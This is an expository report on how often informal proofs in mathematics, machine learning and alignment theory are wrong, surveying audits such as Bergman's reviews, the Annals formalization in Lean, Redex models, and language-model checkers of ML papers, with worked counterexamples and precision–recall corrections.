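# How Often Informal Proofs in Machine Learning and Alignment Theory Are Wrong

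## What counts as a wrong proof, and how errors are counted

A mathematical proof derives a statement, the theorem, from definitions and stated assumptions, called hypotheses. Machine learning uses theorems to guarantee, for example, that a training algorithm settles on a solution or that a published statistic reveals little about any one person. Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, also uses theorems, often about idealized agents that nobody could build. Researchers write most of these proofs in prose, and at most a few people check them.

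An informal proof is a prose argument that mixes sentences with formulas and omits steps that its author expects a trained reader to supply. A formal proof states every step in a computer language, and a program called a proof assistant accepts it only if each step follows from stated definitions, hypotheses and earlier results. Translating an informal statement and its proof into this form is called formalization. Most recent formalization projects use a proof assistant called Lean, whose main library, Mathlib, contains many definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

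Stock phrases stand in for much of what informal proofs omit. For example, a proof in statistics or learning theory may use "by dominated convergence" to justify moving a limit inside an integral. This refers to the theorem that if functions $f_n$ converge to $f$, their integrals converge to the integral of $f$, provided that one function $g$ with a finite integral bounds them all. Without such a $g$, the step can fail. Let $f_n$ equal $n$ strictly between 0 and $1/n$, and 0 everywhere else. Each $f_n$ has integral 1, but at every point the values are eventually all 0, so the limit has integral 0. No $g$ with a finite integral bounds all these functions, and moving the limit inside the integral would give the false result that 1 equals 0.

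Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, sets out what Lean demands in place of the phrase. The user must supply four things:

- a proof that each $f_n$ is measurable, meaning regular enough for the integral to make sense;
- a function $g$, with a proof that its integral is finite;
- a proof that $|f_n| \leq g$ for every $n$, except perhaps on a set of size zero;
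- a proof that $f_n$ converges to $f$, with the same allowance.

If a step needs a hypothesis that is missing, Lean rejects the step and shows which hypothesis it needs, whereas in a prose proof a reader has to notice the omission. Lean still certifies only that the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses. People must judge whether the formal statement means what the author meant, and a statement that doesn't is called a misformalization.

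### Four outcomes

The least serious error in a published theorem or its proof is a typo. A 2024 paper by Alexander Smith in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, defines a constant as the "least real number" with a certain property. He meant the greatest, as the numbers with that property have no lower bound. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, caught the slip while writing the main theorems of 50 *Annals* papers in Lean.

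A gap is a step that the written argument does not justify, though the conclusion may still be true. Many gaps can be filled in one line. For example, if a proof applies dominated convergence to functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose values also lie between 0 and 1, but never names a dominating function $g$, the constant function $g = 1$ works. Other gaps are much harder to fill. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) recounts that the referee Nick Katz found a gap in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles submitted in 1993. In September 1994, Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor were close to giving up on it, but they did get past it.

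Sometimes the theorem itself needs an extra hypothesis. One of the 50 *Annals* theorems gives an upper bound on a probability, strictly between 0 and 1, as a multiple of $\log \ell$, where $\ell$ is a positive whole number. The bound fails for $\ell = 1$, because the logarithm is 0 and the probability is positive. Requiring $\ell \geq 2$ fixes this. The printed theorem was technically false, since the counterexample meets every stated hypothesis, but no expert would have learned anything false from it. A missing hypothesis can also rule out the applications people wanted, and then adding it makes the theorem much less useful.

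Last, a theorem can be false beyond saving. Write $\zeta(s)$ for the sum of $n^{-s}$ over all positive integers $n$, and $P(s)$ for the same sum over primes only. In 2016 a journal published a claim equivalent to

$$\frac{2}{\zeta(s)} = 2 - 2P(s) + P(s)^2 - P(2s)$$

for every integer $s > 1$. Brent put $s = 2$ and got 1.2158542 on the left and 1.2230397 on the right. The two sides also differ in kind: written out term by term, the left side contains $-2 \cdot 30^{-s}$ and the right side has no such term, because nothing on the right can produce a number with three distinct prime factors. Another author had by then built a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis on a version of this identity.

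Two of these outcomes leave the theorem unchanged, which may be all that matters to people who use theorems rather than study proofs. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* divides errors into wrong proofs of true theorems and "proofs" of false ones. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors suffice for any map stood for 11 years before anyone noticed the error, but the theorem turned out to be true. Branwen finds far more cases like Kempe's than false theorems: "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right." Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition and could fix all but one without major changes to the theorems.

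Branwen calls this evidence anecdotal, and some of it is third-hand. The suggested explanation is that mathematicians have a trained sense for which statements are true, and mostly try to prove those. Anders Sandberg, whom Branwen quotes, suspects that this sense is specific to a domain and weakens in messy, interdisciplinary subjects such as risk assessment. If so, the reassuring ratio from pure mathematics may not hold in machine learning theory, and is even less likely to hold for theorems about AI safety, where researchers have had few results to train their intuition on.

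The published "error rate" depends heavily on which outcomes go into it. Among the 50 *Annals* papers, Browning and colleagues list slips in the printed statements of nine, or 18%. In seven, or 14%, an audit by AI models turned up a missing and mostly trivial assumption without which the theorem was false. None of the slips changed the result that the authors had intended, and by 2 October 2026 outside teams had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 corrected statements. So the share of false theorems is 14% on one reading, and the share known to be beyond repair is zero. (The project favored theorems that were easy to state in Lean and compared statements, so it puts no figure on gaps in the proofs.)

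In machine learning, the error rate varies more with what counts as an error. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from three leading venues. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them, including wrong cross-references and typos in formulas. It flagged a potentially substantive mistake, such as an invalid proof or a wrong formula in a main result, in 23.8% to 36.0% of papers, depending on the venue. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, whose figure of one-third for mathematics papers is often repeated, counts only incorrect statements that the author believed. He admits that this requires guessing what the author believed.

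### How errors come to light

Nathanson (2008), in *Desperately seeking mathematical truth*, thinks that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed. He says someone reads the introduction and the statements, glances at the proofs and recommends publication. *Accepted proofs* (2023) describes a milder habit, in which a referee who has seen a type of argument before checks only the details most likely to fail. Both are opinions from inside the profession and are not based on counts.

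Later readers do not reliably catch errors in proofs. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, gave an example from his own work in his lecture slides *Univalent Foundations* (2014). From 1993, several groups studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their work. Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false only after Pierre Deligne took notes at his lectures in 1999–2000 and checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications. Voevodsky concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author that resembles correct arguments "is hardly ever checked in detail."

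A counterexample refutes a theorem without showing where its proof went wrong, which can delay acceptance of the refutation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that the main theorem of a 1989 paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. Simpson could not identify the faulty step, and Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until 2013. Voevodsky told Nautilus (*In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*) that he and Kapranov had proved the difficult cases but never checked the simple one, where the theorem fails. The statistician Andrew Gelman accepted a counterexample more readily. In Retraction Watch's *Retractions aren't enough* (2016), he recalls learning that a theorem of his was false when someone mailed him a counterexample several years after publication.

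Plugging in numbers takes the least work of any test, and Brent recommends it for any identity, but it can miss small errors. A formula in his own 1976 paper lacked a term smaller than one part in a hundred billion, which was too small to show up on the computer he used to test it, since that carried only about eight decimals. Nobody noticed for 21 years, until Donald Knuth was revising a textbook that relied on the paper. Formalization catches errors of any size in what it covers, but it takes much more work. A language model can read thousands of papers quickly, but it misses errors and raises false alarms.

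Counting errata and retractions understates the error rate. They appear only if someone rechecks the paper, reports the problem and persuades the authors, and the venue has a place to print the correction. Most papers are never rechecked, and many reported problems are never corrected. Of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on the comment site PubPeer, only 21.5% received a correction, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*. Gelman's four correction notices, collected in *Those correction notices, in full* (2024), appeared between 5 and 18 years after the papers.

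Machine learning papers appear mainly at conferences. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the largest ones have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no mechanism for attaching an erratum. One of their examples is a formula in an influential OpenAI paper on training language models with human feedback, for how far a model's outputs shift when one keeps only the best of $n$ samples. The paper presented the formula as exact, but it is an upper bound, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no re-examination of the studies that used it as an equality.

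Known errors are also, to a large extent, errors in well-read papers, because those papers receive more scrutiny. *The Retraction Penalty* reports that *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* retracted papers at 9.6 times the background rate, and that retracted papers had been cited more than others before their retraction. *Errata in medical publications* found a correlation of 0.869 between a journal's impact factor and its rate of errata. Neither study concerns mathematics, and prestigious journals may publish riskier work. But one statistical model of biomedical retractions, which tried to separate scrutiny from error, estimated that the retraction rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal received the scrutiny of the top tier, roughly 16 to 160 times the recorded rate of 0.000063.

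### Precision and recall

Any check that reports errors, human or machine, has two failure rates to measure. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Recall is the share of real errors that the check reports. The number of real errors found equals reported errors times precision, and it also equals all real errors times recall. Hence

$$\text{real errors} = \text{reported errors} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

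Suppose a checker reports 60 serious proof errors in 1,000 papers. Experts review the reports and confirm 48, so precision is 0.8. In a separate test, the checker finds 60 of 100 planted errors, so recall is 0.6. The estimate is $60 \times 0.8 / 0.6 = 80$ real errors, or 8% of the papers if no paper has more than one.

Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper. Bianchi and colleagues measured precision by having people review 316 reports, but to measure recall they had to plant 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. If true recall in the invented example were 0.3, the estimate would double to 160.

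Detection rates also depend on the kind of error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them pooled caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where information had been deleted from the text. A missing hypothesis, which can make a theorem false, is also an omission, so recall measured on inserted mistakes could overstate how often such errors are caught. The test did not count false alarms, so it measured recall but not precision. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports neither recall nor precision, so its rates could be too high or too low. In it, language models flagged errors in 3.6% to 13.6% of mathematics papers, depending on the field, and the rate for category theory is given as 6.1% in one place and 0% in another.

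### From an error rate to the probability of a claim

An error rate matters most when someone relies on a theorem to rule out a disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula for this. Let $X$ be the event in question and let $A$ mean that the argument about it is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

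The argument gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts this probability at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the case where the argument is flawed.

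The invented 8% can go into the same formula. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a system breaks a safety limit with probability at most one in a million, but that the probability is 1% (also an invented number) if the proof is unsound. The formula gives at most $0.000001 \times 0.92 + 0.01 \times 0.08$, or about 0.0008, which is some 800 times the theorem's bound. Branwen's observation affects the 1%. If most unsound proofs have true conclusions, $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$ is small and even a high rate of wrong proofs adds little risk, but the added risk is much larger if the unsound proofs in a field tend to have false conclusions.

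Ord and colleagues concede that nobody knows these inputs well, but argue that crude values are enough to expose an implausibly good bound. They answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk by pointing out that when the stated probability is tiny, almost any other value is higher. To estimate $P(A)$, they split soundness into an adequate background theory, an adequate model of the situation and correct calculations. A proof assistant can make the correctness of the calculations close to certain, but it doesn't make the theory or the model more likely to be adequate. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion also helps, since both must then fail, but two proofs that cite the same false lemma are not independent.

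## Error rates in audited samples of mathematics and computer science

Estimating how often proofs are unsound requires checking a fixed set of papers and counting both the sound and the flawed ones. Few people have done this. The existing samples, which come from pure mathematics and programming language theory, are the nearest comparison for machine learning theory.

### One careful reader

The one-third error rate that Lamport popularized comes from papers reviewed by one person, George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley. Bergman reviewed articles for *Mathematical Reviews* and, unlike most of its reviewers, read them closely enough to find errors. In the early 1990s or before, he showed Lamport the 51 reviews he had written so far, and Lamport judged that 17 of them described a paper with an error.

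For about ten years Lamport told audiences that a third of refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. In 2019 he apologized and changed this to incorrect proofs or theorems, which is a much weaker claim. Of the 51 papers, 17 were flawed, but only 8 (16%) had an incorrect result. Two of those eight were wrong because they relied on results from two other papers that Bergman had also found to be incorrect. A referee who checks only the paper at hand can easily miss such an error.

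*Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) gives figures for all 84 reviews that Bergman wrote. Of the papers reviewed, 28 contained errors, again exactly a third, and 11 (13%) had incorrect results. So 39% of the flawed papers had a false result, which only narrowly fits Branwen's remark that the results usually survive.

Lamport worked from Bergman's reviews and counted only mistakes that he thought were serious and hard to correct. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found it somewhat reassuring that the totals matched. The match is weaker support than it seems, because one review was borderline the second time and he counted it as no error in order to match the earlier total. He has invited others to classify the reviews independently.

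The sample has other defects, most of which Lamport points out himself. The papers are not a random sample, and all of them are in or near ring theory, Bergman's own area. Two of the papers counted as sound only corrected errors from Bergman's earlier reviews, and leaving them out gives 28 of 82, or 34%. Bergman may also have overlooked errors, in which case the true share in these papers is higher. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should do much better or worse, but he has no data from them. He looked for other figures and found only an article by Joseph Grcar on how many papers receive a published correction, and Grcar thinks that few errors lead to one.

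### Running the definitions

A paper on the theory of programming languages typically defines a small language, gives rules for how its programs run, and proves something about every program in the language. A common theorem is that a program which passes the type checker never reaches an unfinished state where no rule applies. Researchers can test such a theorem by turning the paper's definitions into software.

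*Run Your Research* (Klein, Clements and colleagues, 2012) checked nine papers from the 2009 International Conference on Functional Programming by rewriting their definitions in Redex, a language for building executable models of other languages. It found mistakes in all nine. Building a model in Redex often takes no more effort than typesetting the same rules for print. The model's author can then run it on examples, or generate random programs and look for one that violates the theorem.

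Running an executable model of a paper's definitions catches errors that readers miss. Suppose a paper gives a rule for "if true then A else B" but omits the rule for "if false". A reader knows what "if" means and supplies the missing rule without noticing. The executable model gets stuck on the first program whose condition is false, which shows that the theorem that programs never get stuck is false as printed.

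Finding mistakes in all nine papers is strong evidence that mistakes are common, even with so small a sample. If fewer than 72% of comparable papers contained a mistake, nine papers chosen at random would all contain one less than 5% of the time. But all nine came from one conference in one year. The count also includes papers with any mistake, so it is more comparable to the 99.2% that Bianchi and colleagues' language-model checker reported for machine learning papers than to Lamport's third. Redex tests theorems without proving them, so further errors may remain undiscovered.

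### Rewriting theorems and proofs in Lean

Browning and colleagues wrote 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean, and seven were false as printed, even though the journal's standards are far more demanding than most. The authors and referees had missed these errors, as had the team in its own manual review. The team discovered them in three rounds of audits with two AI models, which also found mistakes in 11 of the team's formalizations.

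Manjul Bhargava's 2025 theorem on random polynomials shows how small these slips are. It concerns polynomials $x^n + a_1x^{n-1} + \dots + a_n$ with integer coefficients between $-H$ and $H$. Each polynomial's Galois group records the symmetries among its roots, and for most polynomials this group is as large as possible. Bhargava proved that the number of exceptions is at most a constant times $H^{n-1}$.

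For $n = 2$ the exceptions are the polynomials that factor as $(x-r)(x-s)$ with whole numbers $r$ and $s$. The last coefficient is $rs$, so $rs$ can be at most $H$ in size. Each positive $r$ up to $H$ leaves about $H/r$ positive choices for $s$, and almost all of these keep the other coefficient in range as well. Adding them up, and halving because the order of $r$ and $s$ doesn't matter, gives about

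$$\frac{1}{2}\left(H + \frac{H}{2} + \frac{H}{3} + \dots + \frac{H}{H}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} H \log H$$

exceptions. This eventually exceeds any constant times $H$, so the theorem fails for $n = 2$. It holds once the statement requires $n \geq 3$.

The other slips are no more serious. One theorem holds only if a set is nonempty, and another fails for polynomials in zero variables. A bound by Larry Guth and James Maynard may fail when a parameter $T$ equals 1, so the Lean version requires $T > 1$. Four of the seven papers have a Fields medalist among their authors, so the slips are a poor measure of mathematical ability. They come from the habit of writing for readers who know which cases to ignore.

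The 50 papers are about a quarter of the 207 that the *Annals* published between 2020 and mid-2026, excluding corrections and retractions. Browning and colleagues rated every paper from 1 to 5 by how hard its main theorem would be to state in Lean. Their sample includes 36 of the 40 easiest papers, 3 of the 56 in the middle group, and none of the 74 in the two hardest groups. It includes 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics but only 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations. The team found that authors in some areas often rely on convention instead of stating details, such as whether a set is measurable or which definition of a "solution" they mean. If the underrepresented areas rely on convention more heavily, 14% is too low for the journal as a whole.

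Outside teams have since written Lean proofs of most of the *Annals* theorems, but these need not follow the published arguments, so they do not show that the published proofs have no gaps.

A project that checks the proofs themselves can find both kinds of defect. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that translates published group theory into Lean. Its long-term target is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic groups that make up every finite group. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the original proof, which spans hundreds of papers and books. The proof of one case still had a gap for more than two decades after they announced the theorem, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in two volumes.

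People gave the system three sources to start from, and it found twelve more as it needed them. In about seven months, using roughly 1,040 pages of this literature, it produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean. Nie and colleagues sort the errors in their sources into two classes. Statement defects make a definition, hypothesis or conclusion incorrect, while proof defects invalidate one or more steps of an argument. They describe three statement defects and one proof defect:

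- Two books print the same wrong letter in the definition of one type of subgroup, so that a condition applies to the group $M$ where it should apply to a smaller group $H$.
- A lemma in one of those books omits the hypothesis that a certain group has an odd number of elements. The author applies the lemma only where this is true.
- A textbook by Bertram Huppert misstates Dickson's theorem, a list of all the subgroups of certain groups.
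- A proof by Graham Higman runs an index up to $m$ where it should stop at $m-1$.

Huppert's error is the easiest to test. For the group $\mathrm{PSL}(2, p^f)$, with $p$ an odd prime, the list of subgroups includes combinations of a group of order $p^m$ with a cyclic group of order $t$. The book requires $t$ to divide both $(p^m-1)/2$ and $p^f-1$, but the correct condition is that $t$ divides both $p^m-1$ and $(p^f-1)/2$. When $p = 3$, $f = 2$ and $m = 1$, the printed condition allows only $t = 1$, while the correct one also allows $t = 2$, which gives a subgroup of order 6. $\mathrm{PSL}(2, 9)$ is the group of even permutations of six objects, and it does contain such a subgroup, generated by rotating objects 1, 2 and 3 and by swapping 1 with 2 while also swapping 4 with 5. The printed theorem misses this subgroup because no other entry in the list covers it.

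The system found counterexamples to Huppert's statement and passed it to people, who corrected it. It also could not resolve the wrong letter in the two books. It repaired the other two defects without help, and Nie and colleagues learned of them only when they reviewed its logs. They warn that this search may have missed some defects, so four is a minimum for those thousand pages and can't be used as an error rate. None of the four invalidated a major theorem, since the system completed Lean proofs of the Feit–Thompson theorem and three other central results.

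### Failures without a denominator

The group theory literature contains more errors than those four defects. On 28 October 2026 the company Axiom Math, whose AI prover produced accepted proofs for 40 of the *Annals* statements, published counterexamples to more than 30 claims in the literature on the classification. These counterexamples are the newest entry in a list that the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein keeps on his website. Bernstein writes in *Proof errors* that Wikipedia's comparable list consists mainly of old examples, which can leave readers thinking the problem has gone away.

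Many of the examples come from cryptography, where people rely on theorems for protection. OCB2 is an authenticated encryption scheme, meaning that it hides a message and lets the recipient detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for it in 2004, and it became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on the scheme.

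Another encryption method, XCB, had a security proof from 2007. In 2024, two research groups independently reported an error in the proof within a week of each other. One group showed that XCB lacks the security property the proof claimed, and discussed the risks for products that use XCB, such as those for disk encryption.

For OCB2 and XCB, the theorems were wrong as well as the proofs. Rogaway's error mattered because the security guarantee was false, and attackers have every reason to look for cases where it fails. A mathematician who cites a theorem with a bad proof usually faces no such opponent. In the formula from Ord and colleagues, the probability of harm given an unsound argument is therefore larger for a security theorem than for a typical result in algebra.

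When a proof turns out to be wrong, sometimes nobody knows whether the theorem is true. In 2007 Semyon Alesker retracted a theorem that the *Annals* had published in 1999, writing, "We do not know if Theorem A is true." In 2022 a group that included Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio reported an error in a quantum information theory proof that the two had published in 2010. Their main result was then no longer known to hold, which put later results that depended on it in doubt.

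The list also includes a long-lasting error in Noel Baker's 1970 argument about functions of a complex variable. Julien Duval eventually noticed the flaw, and in 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that the conclusion was false. By then, other authors had used the argument in generalizations.

Bernstein's list can't give an error rate, because it records only failures and nobody knows how many sound proofs people checked while finding them. A field may have many entries because its proofs are bad or because its readers are careful, and cryptographers have an unusual incentive to be careful. The closest figure to a rate comes from Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, who reported an error in a 2023 algebra paper and mentioned errors in four others out of "a few dozen." If that means about forty papers, the share is roughly one in ten. Bernstein's list does show that refereed papers from the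 last ten years still contain false theorems, some of which are in use.

### Proofs written by AI

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them (0.4%) the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same construction.

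OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026). The revisions included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and fixing an outdated citation. Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. But these are only the problems that surfaced within three days of the release. Hardly anyone could have read all the manuscripts in that time, so the share of problems found is unknown and probably very low.

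In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a checker called OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and found nontrivial mistakes in every one. (The first author is Fan Nie of Stanford, not Tianjiao Nie of FormaTheoria.) Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions of all 11 papers held after revisions.

OSVerify searches for errors and judges their severity in separate steps. A language model splits a proof into two parts, splits those again, and looks for errors in each piece and in the whole. A second model then classifies each suspected error separately, several times over, as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if a large enough share of the classifications for any single error are serious.

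Nie and colleagues measured OSVerify's recall on proofs whose validity they already knew. With a deliberately weak model and a threshold that rejected at most 5% of the valid proofs, OSVerify caught 58% of the invalid proofs of research-level problems. Asking the same model for repeated verdicts on the whole proof caught 36%. They used stronger models for the OpenAI preprints and did not measure those models' recall in this way. OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed it.

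These two results are compatible. OpenAI withdraws a paper when it cannot repair it, and it has withdrawn none of the 11 preprints. If 0.4% of papers were beyond repair, a random sample of 11 would include none of them about 96% of the time. OSVerify's count covers mistakes that authors can fix, and OpenAI's 14 revisions are a very incomplete count of such mistakes. The samples also differ. Each of the 11 preprints presents a solution to a central problem in its area, so they may be longer and harder than most of the 722.

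### How definition and sampling change the rate

The table groups the counts by how serious an error had to be before it was counted. A dash marks a category with no count.

| Papers | With a mistake of the kind counted | With a result false as printed | With a result not rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergman's reviews, classified by Lamport | 28 of 84 (33%), serious errors only | 11 of 84 (13%) | – |
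| Conference papers modeled by Klein and colleagues | 9 of 9 | – | – |
| *Annals* papers, Browning and colleagues | 9 of 50 (18%), statements only | 7 of 50 (14%) | none known |
| OpenAI preprints checked with OSVerify | 11 of 11 | – | none |
| OpenAI's October release, after three days | 17 of 722 (2.4%) | – | 3 of 722 (0.4%) |

Bergman's 13% and the similar 14% from the *Annals* measure different things. Lamport left out mistakes that are easy to correct, and a word or two corrects nearly every slip in the *Annals* statements, so by his definition the *Annals* figure would be close to zero. By Browning and colleagues' definition, a theorem that fails only for $n = 2$ counts as false, so the figure for Bergman's papers would probably rise.

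The small size of the samples matters less than the definition of an error. If the papers had been drawn at random, 28 of 84 would be compatible with a true rate of about 24% to 44%, and 7 of 50 with a rate of about 7% to 26%. Those ranges are wide, but changing the definition can move the rate from nearly zero to 100% in the same set of papers, as the 11 preprints show.

However, the papers were not randomly sampled, and the intervals do not account for that. Bergman's papers and the *Annals* papers also come from journals, whereas most machine learning theory appears at conferences, where reviewers work to a fixed deadline. In that respect, machine learning theory is most like the nine papers that Klein and colleagues modeled, which have the highest error rate in the table but were also judged by the loosest definition of a mistake.

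## Machine-learning papers checked by language models

The large machine learning conferences publish far more papers than one careful reader like Bergman could review. A language model can check them cheaply. Bianchi and colleagues' December 2025 audit cost less than $0.50 per paper, though its raw counts still need correcting for precision and recall.

### Mistakes in 2,500 papers

Bianchi and colleagues randomly sampled papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and the journal TMLR, with about the same number from each year. GPT-5 read each paper and listed its objective mistakes, those with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, invalid derivations and tables that contradict the text. In a second pass, it rechecked every item, dropped those it judged to be false alarms, and marked the ones that were potentially substantive.

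| Venue | Papers | Reported mistakes per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake | Change in mistakes per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% | 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% | 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% | 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025 |

The 2,500 papers averaged 4.66 reported mistakes each. Of these mistakes, 54.0% were in mathematics or formulas (about 2.5 per paper), 31.4% in the text, 9.3% in tables and figures, and 5.3% in cross-references. ICLR's figures are lower partly because its sample goes back to 2018 and the counts rose over time.

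A mistake counts as "substantive" if it could change some of the results, alter how people interpret them, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. One paper described a data set of about 0.3 million sentence pairs as having 30 million, and both the checker and the human reviewer called the error substantive. The 23.8% to 36.0% is therefore not the share of papers with a broken theorem, and many of the sampled papers may have no theorems.

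Longer files do not fully explain the rise over time. NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main PDF only in 2024–2025, which gave the checker more text to search in recent papers. But when Bianchi and colleagues reran it on just the first 10 pages of each NeurIPS paper, both the number of mistakes and the share of papers with a substantive one still rose. Recent papers could still contain more formulas in the same 10 pages. The checker could also work better on recent papers, since Bianchi and colleagues did not break down precision and recall by year.

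### From reported mistakes to real ones

The 316 reports that Bianchi and colleagues reviewed came from 60 papers, and they confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. Of the 90 planted mistakes, the checker found 60.0% on average over three runs. Applying both corrections to the average gives

$$4.66 \times \frac{0.832}{0.60} \approx 6.5$$

real mistakes per paper. Recall was somewhat better for planted mathematical mistakes, at 66.7%. If precision for mathematics matches the overall figure, the same calculation gives about 3.1 real mistakes in mathematics or formulas per paper.

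These estimates are rough. All 60 papers in the precision test had at least one report marked substantive, but about 73% of the full sample had none, and reports on those papers may be wrong more often. If precision across the whole sample were 0.7, the estimate would fall from 6.5 to 5.4.

The recall figure is less reliable, because planted errors can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They can be easier because they usually contradict the correct text around them, while an author who makes a real mistake tends to carry it through the rest of the argument. But finding some of the 90 required specialist knowledge, such as the definition of a Wasserstein barycenter (a kind of average of probability distributions), whereas many natural mistakes are simple slips. Litvak points out that nobody knows how errors are distributed in real papers, so nobody can weight a test of planted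 errors to match.

Recall also depends on the model and on how obvious the errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning preprints from July 2026. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 91.1% of the mathematical errors. But three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of all errors they found. Most systems did better on obvious errors, such as adding quantities with incompatible units, than on subtle ones, such as a wrong sign on a minor term. Errors that authors and reviewers missed are probably subtle more often than planted ones are. If so, the checker's true recall is below 60% and the real number of mistakes is above 6.5.

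Severity is also partly a matter of opinion. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were marked as substantive by both. Bianchi and colleagues found that human reviewers also disagreed with each other, and advise caution about the exact counts.

The false alarms often had mundane causes. In one paper, the conversion from PDF to text lost a square root sign, so a correct bound of $1/\sqrt{n}$ became an incorrect $1/n$. In another, the conversion lost the indentation that showed which "if" an "else" belonged to. A third paper clearly defined $Z$ as a vector of probabilities, but the checker misread it as something else, probably because other papers use the letter differently.

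An audit without such validation can be badly misleading. In November 2026, a widely shared post reported 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had found in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026) writes in *In defense of astrophysics* that many of these were the model's own errors, which experts spotted quickly. The first item on the list concerned a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. An astronomer who knew the paper thought the wording was a little generous but supported by the evidence.

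Precision can be much higher when a model can test a suspected error by running code. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, compared the claims in 100 empirical NeurIPS papers with the papers' code. About half of the findings came with a check that a reader could run. Machine learning researchers reviewed 120 findings and judged 1.7% incorrect. Gaps in prose proofs can seldom be tested this way, and mathematical criticisms were the main source of false alarms in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues.

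### Four faulty steps

Bianchi and colleagues' examples are more informative about proofs than the averages. One comes from an ICLR 2021 paper on neural networks that turn a graph into a single output. The graphs consist of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node starts with a feature, and each layer computes a new value for every node from its old value and its parents' values. A pooling function $R$ then combines the values that the terminal nodes (those without children) had at each layer.

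According to the theorem, two different graphs get different outputs if the layer functions and $R$ are injective, meaning that different inputs never give the same output. The proof takes two graphs with the same output and concludes, because $R$ is injective, that they have the same terminal nodes and that each of these nodes has the same values in both graphs.

That doesn't follow. The input to $R$ is a multiset, a collection in which repeats count but order and labels do not. Equal outputs show only that the two multisets contain the same values, which may have come from different nodes or layers.

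The human reviewer found a counterexample using a one-layer network and two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes have features 0 and 2 in the first graph and 1 and 3 in the second. The layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, which is injective, so the updated values are 1 and 3 in the first graph and 0 and 2 in the second. For both graphs, $R$ receives the initial and updated values together as the collection $\{0, 1, 2, 3\}$, so the outputs are equal and the theorem is false.

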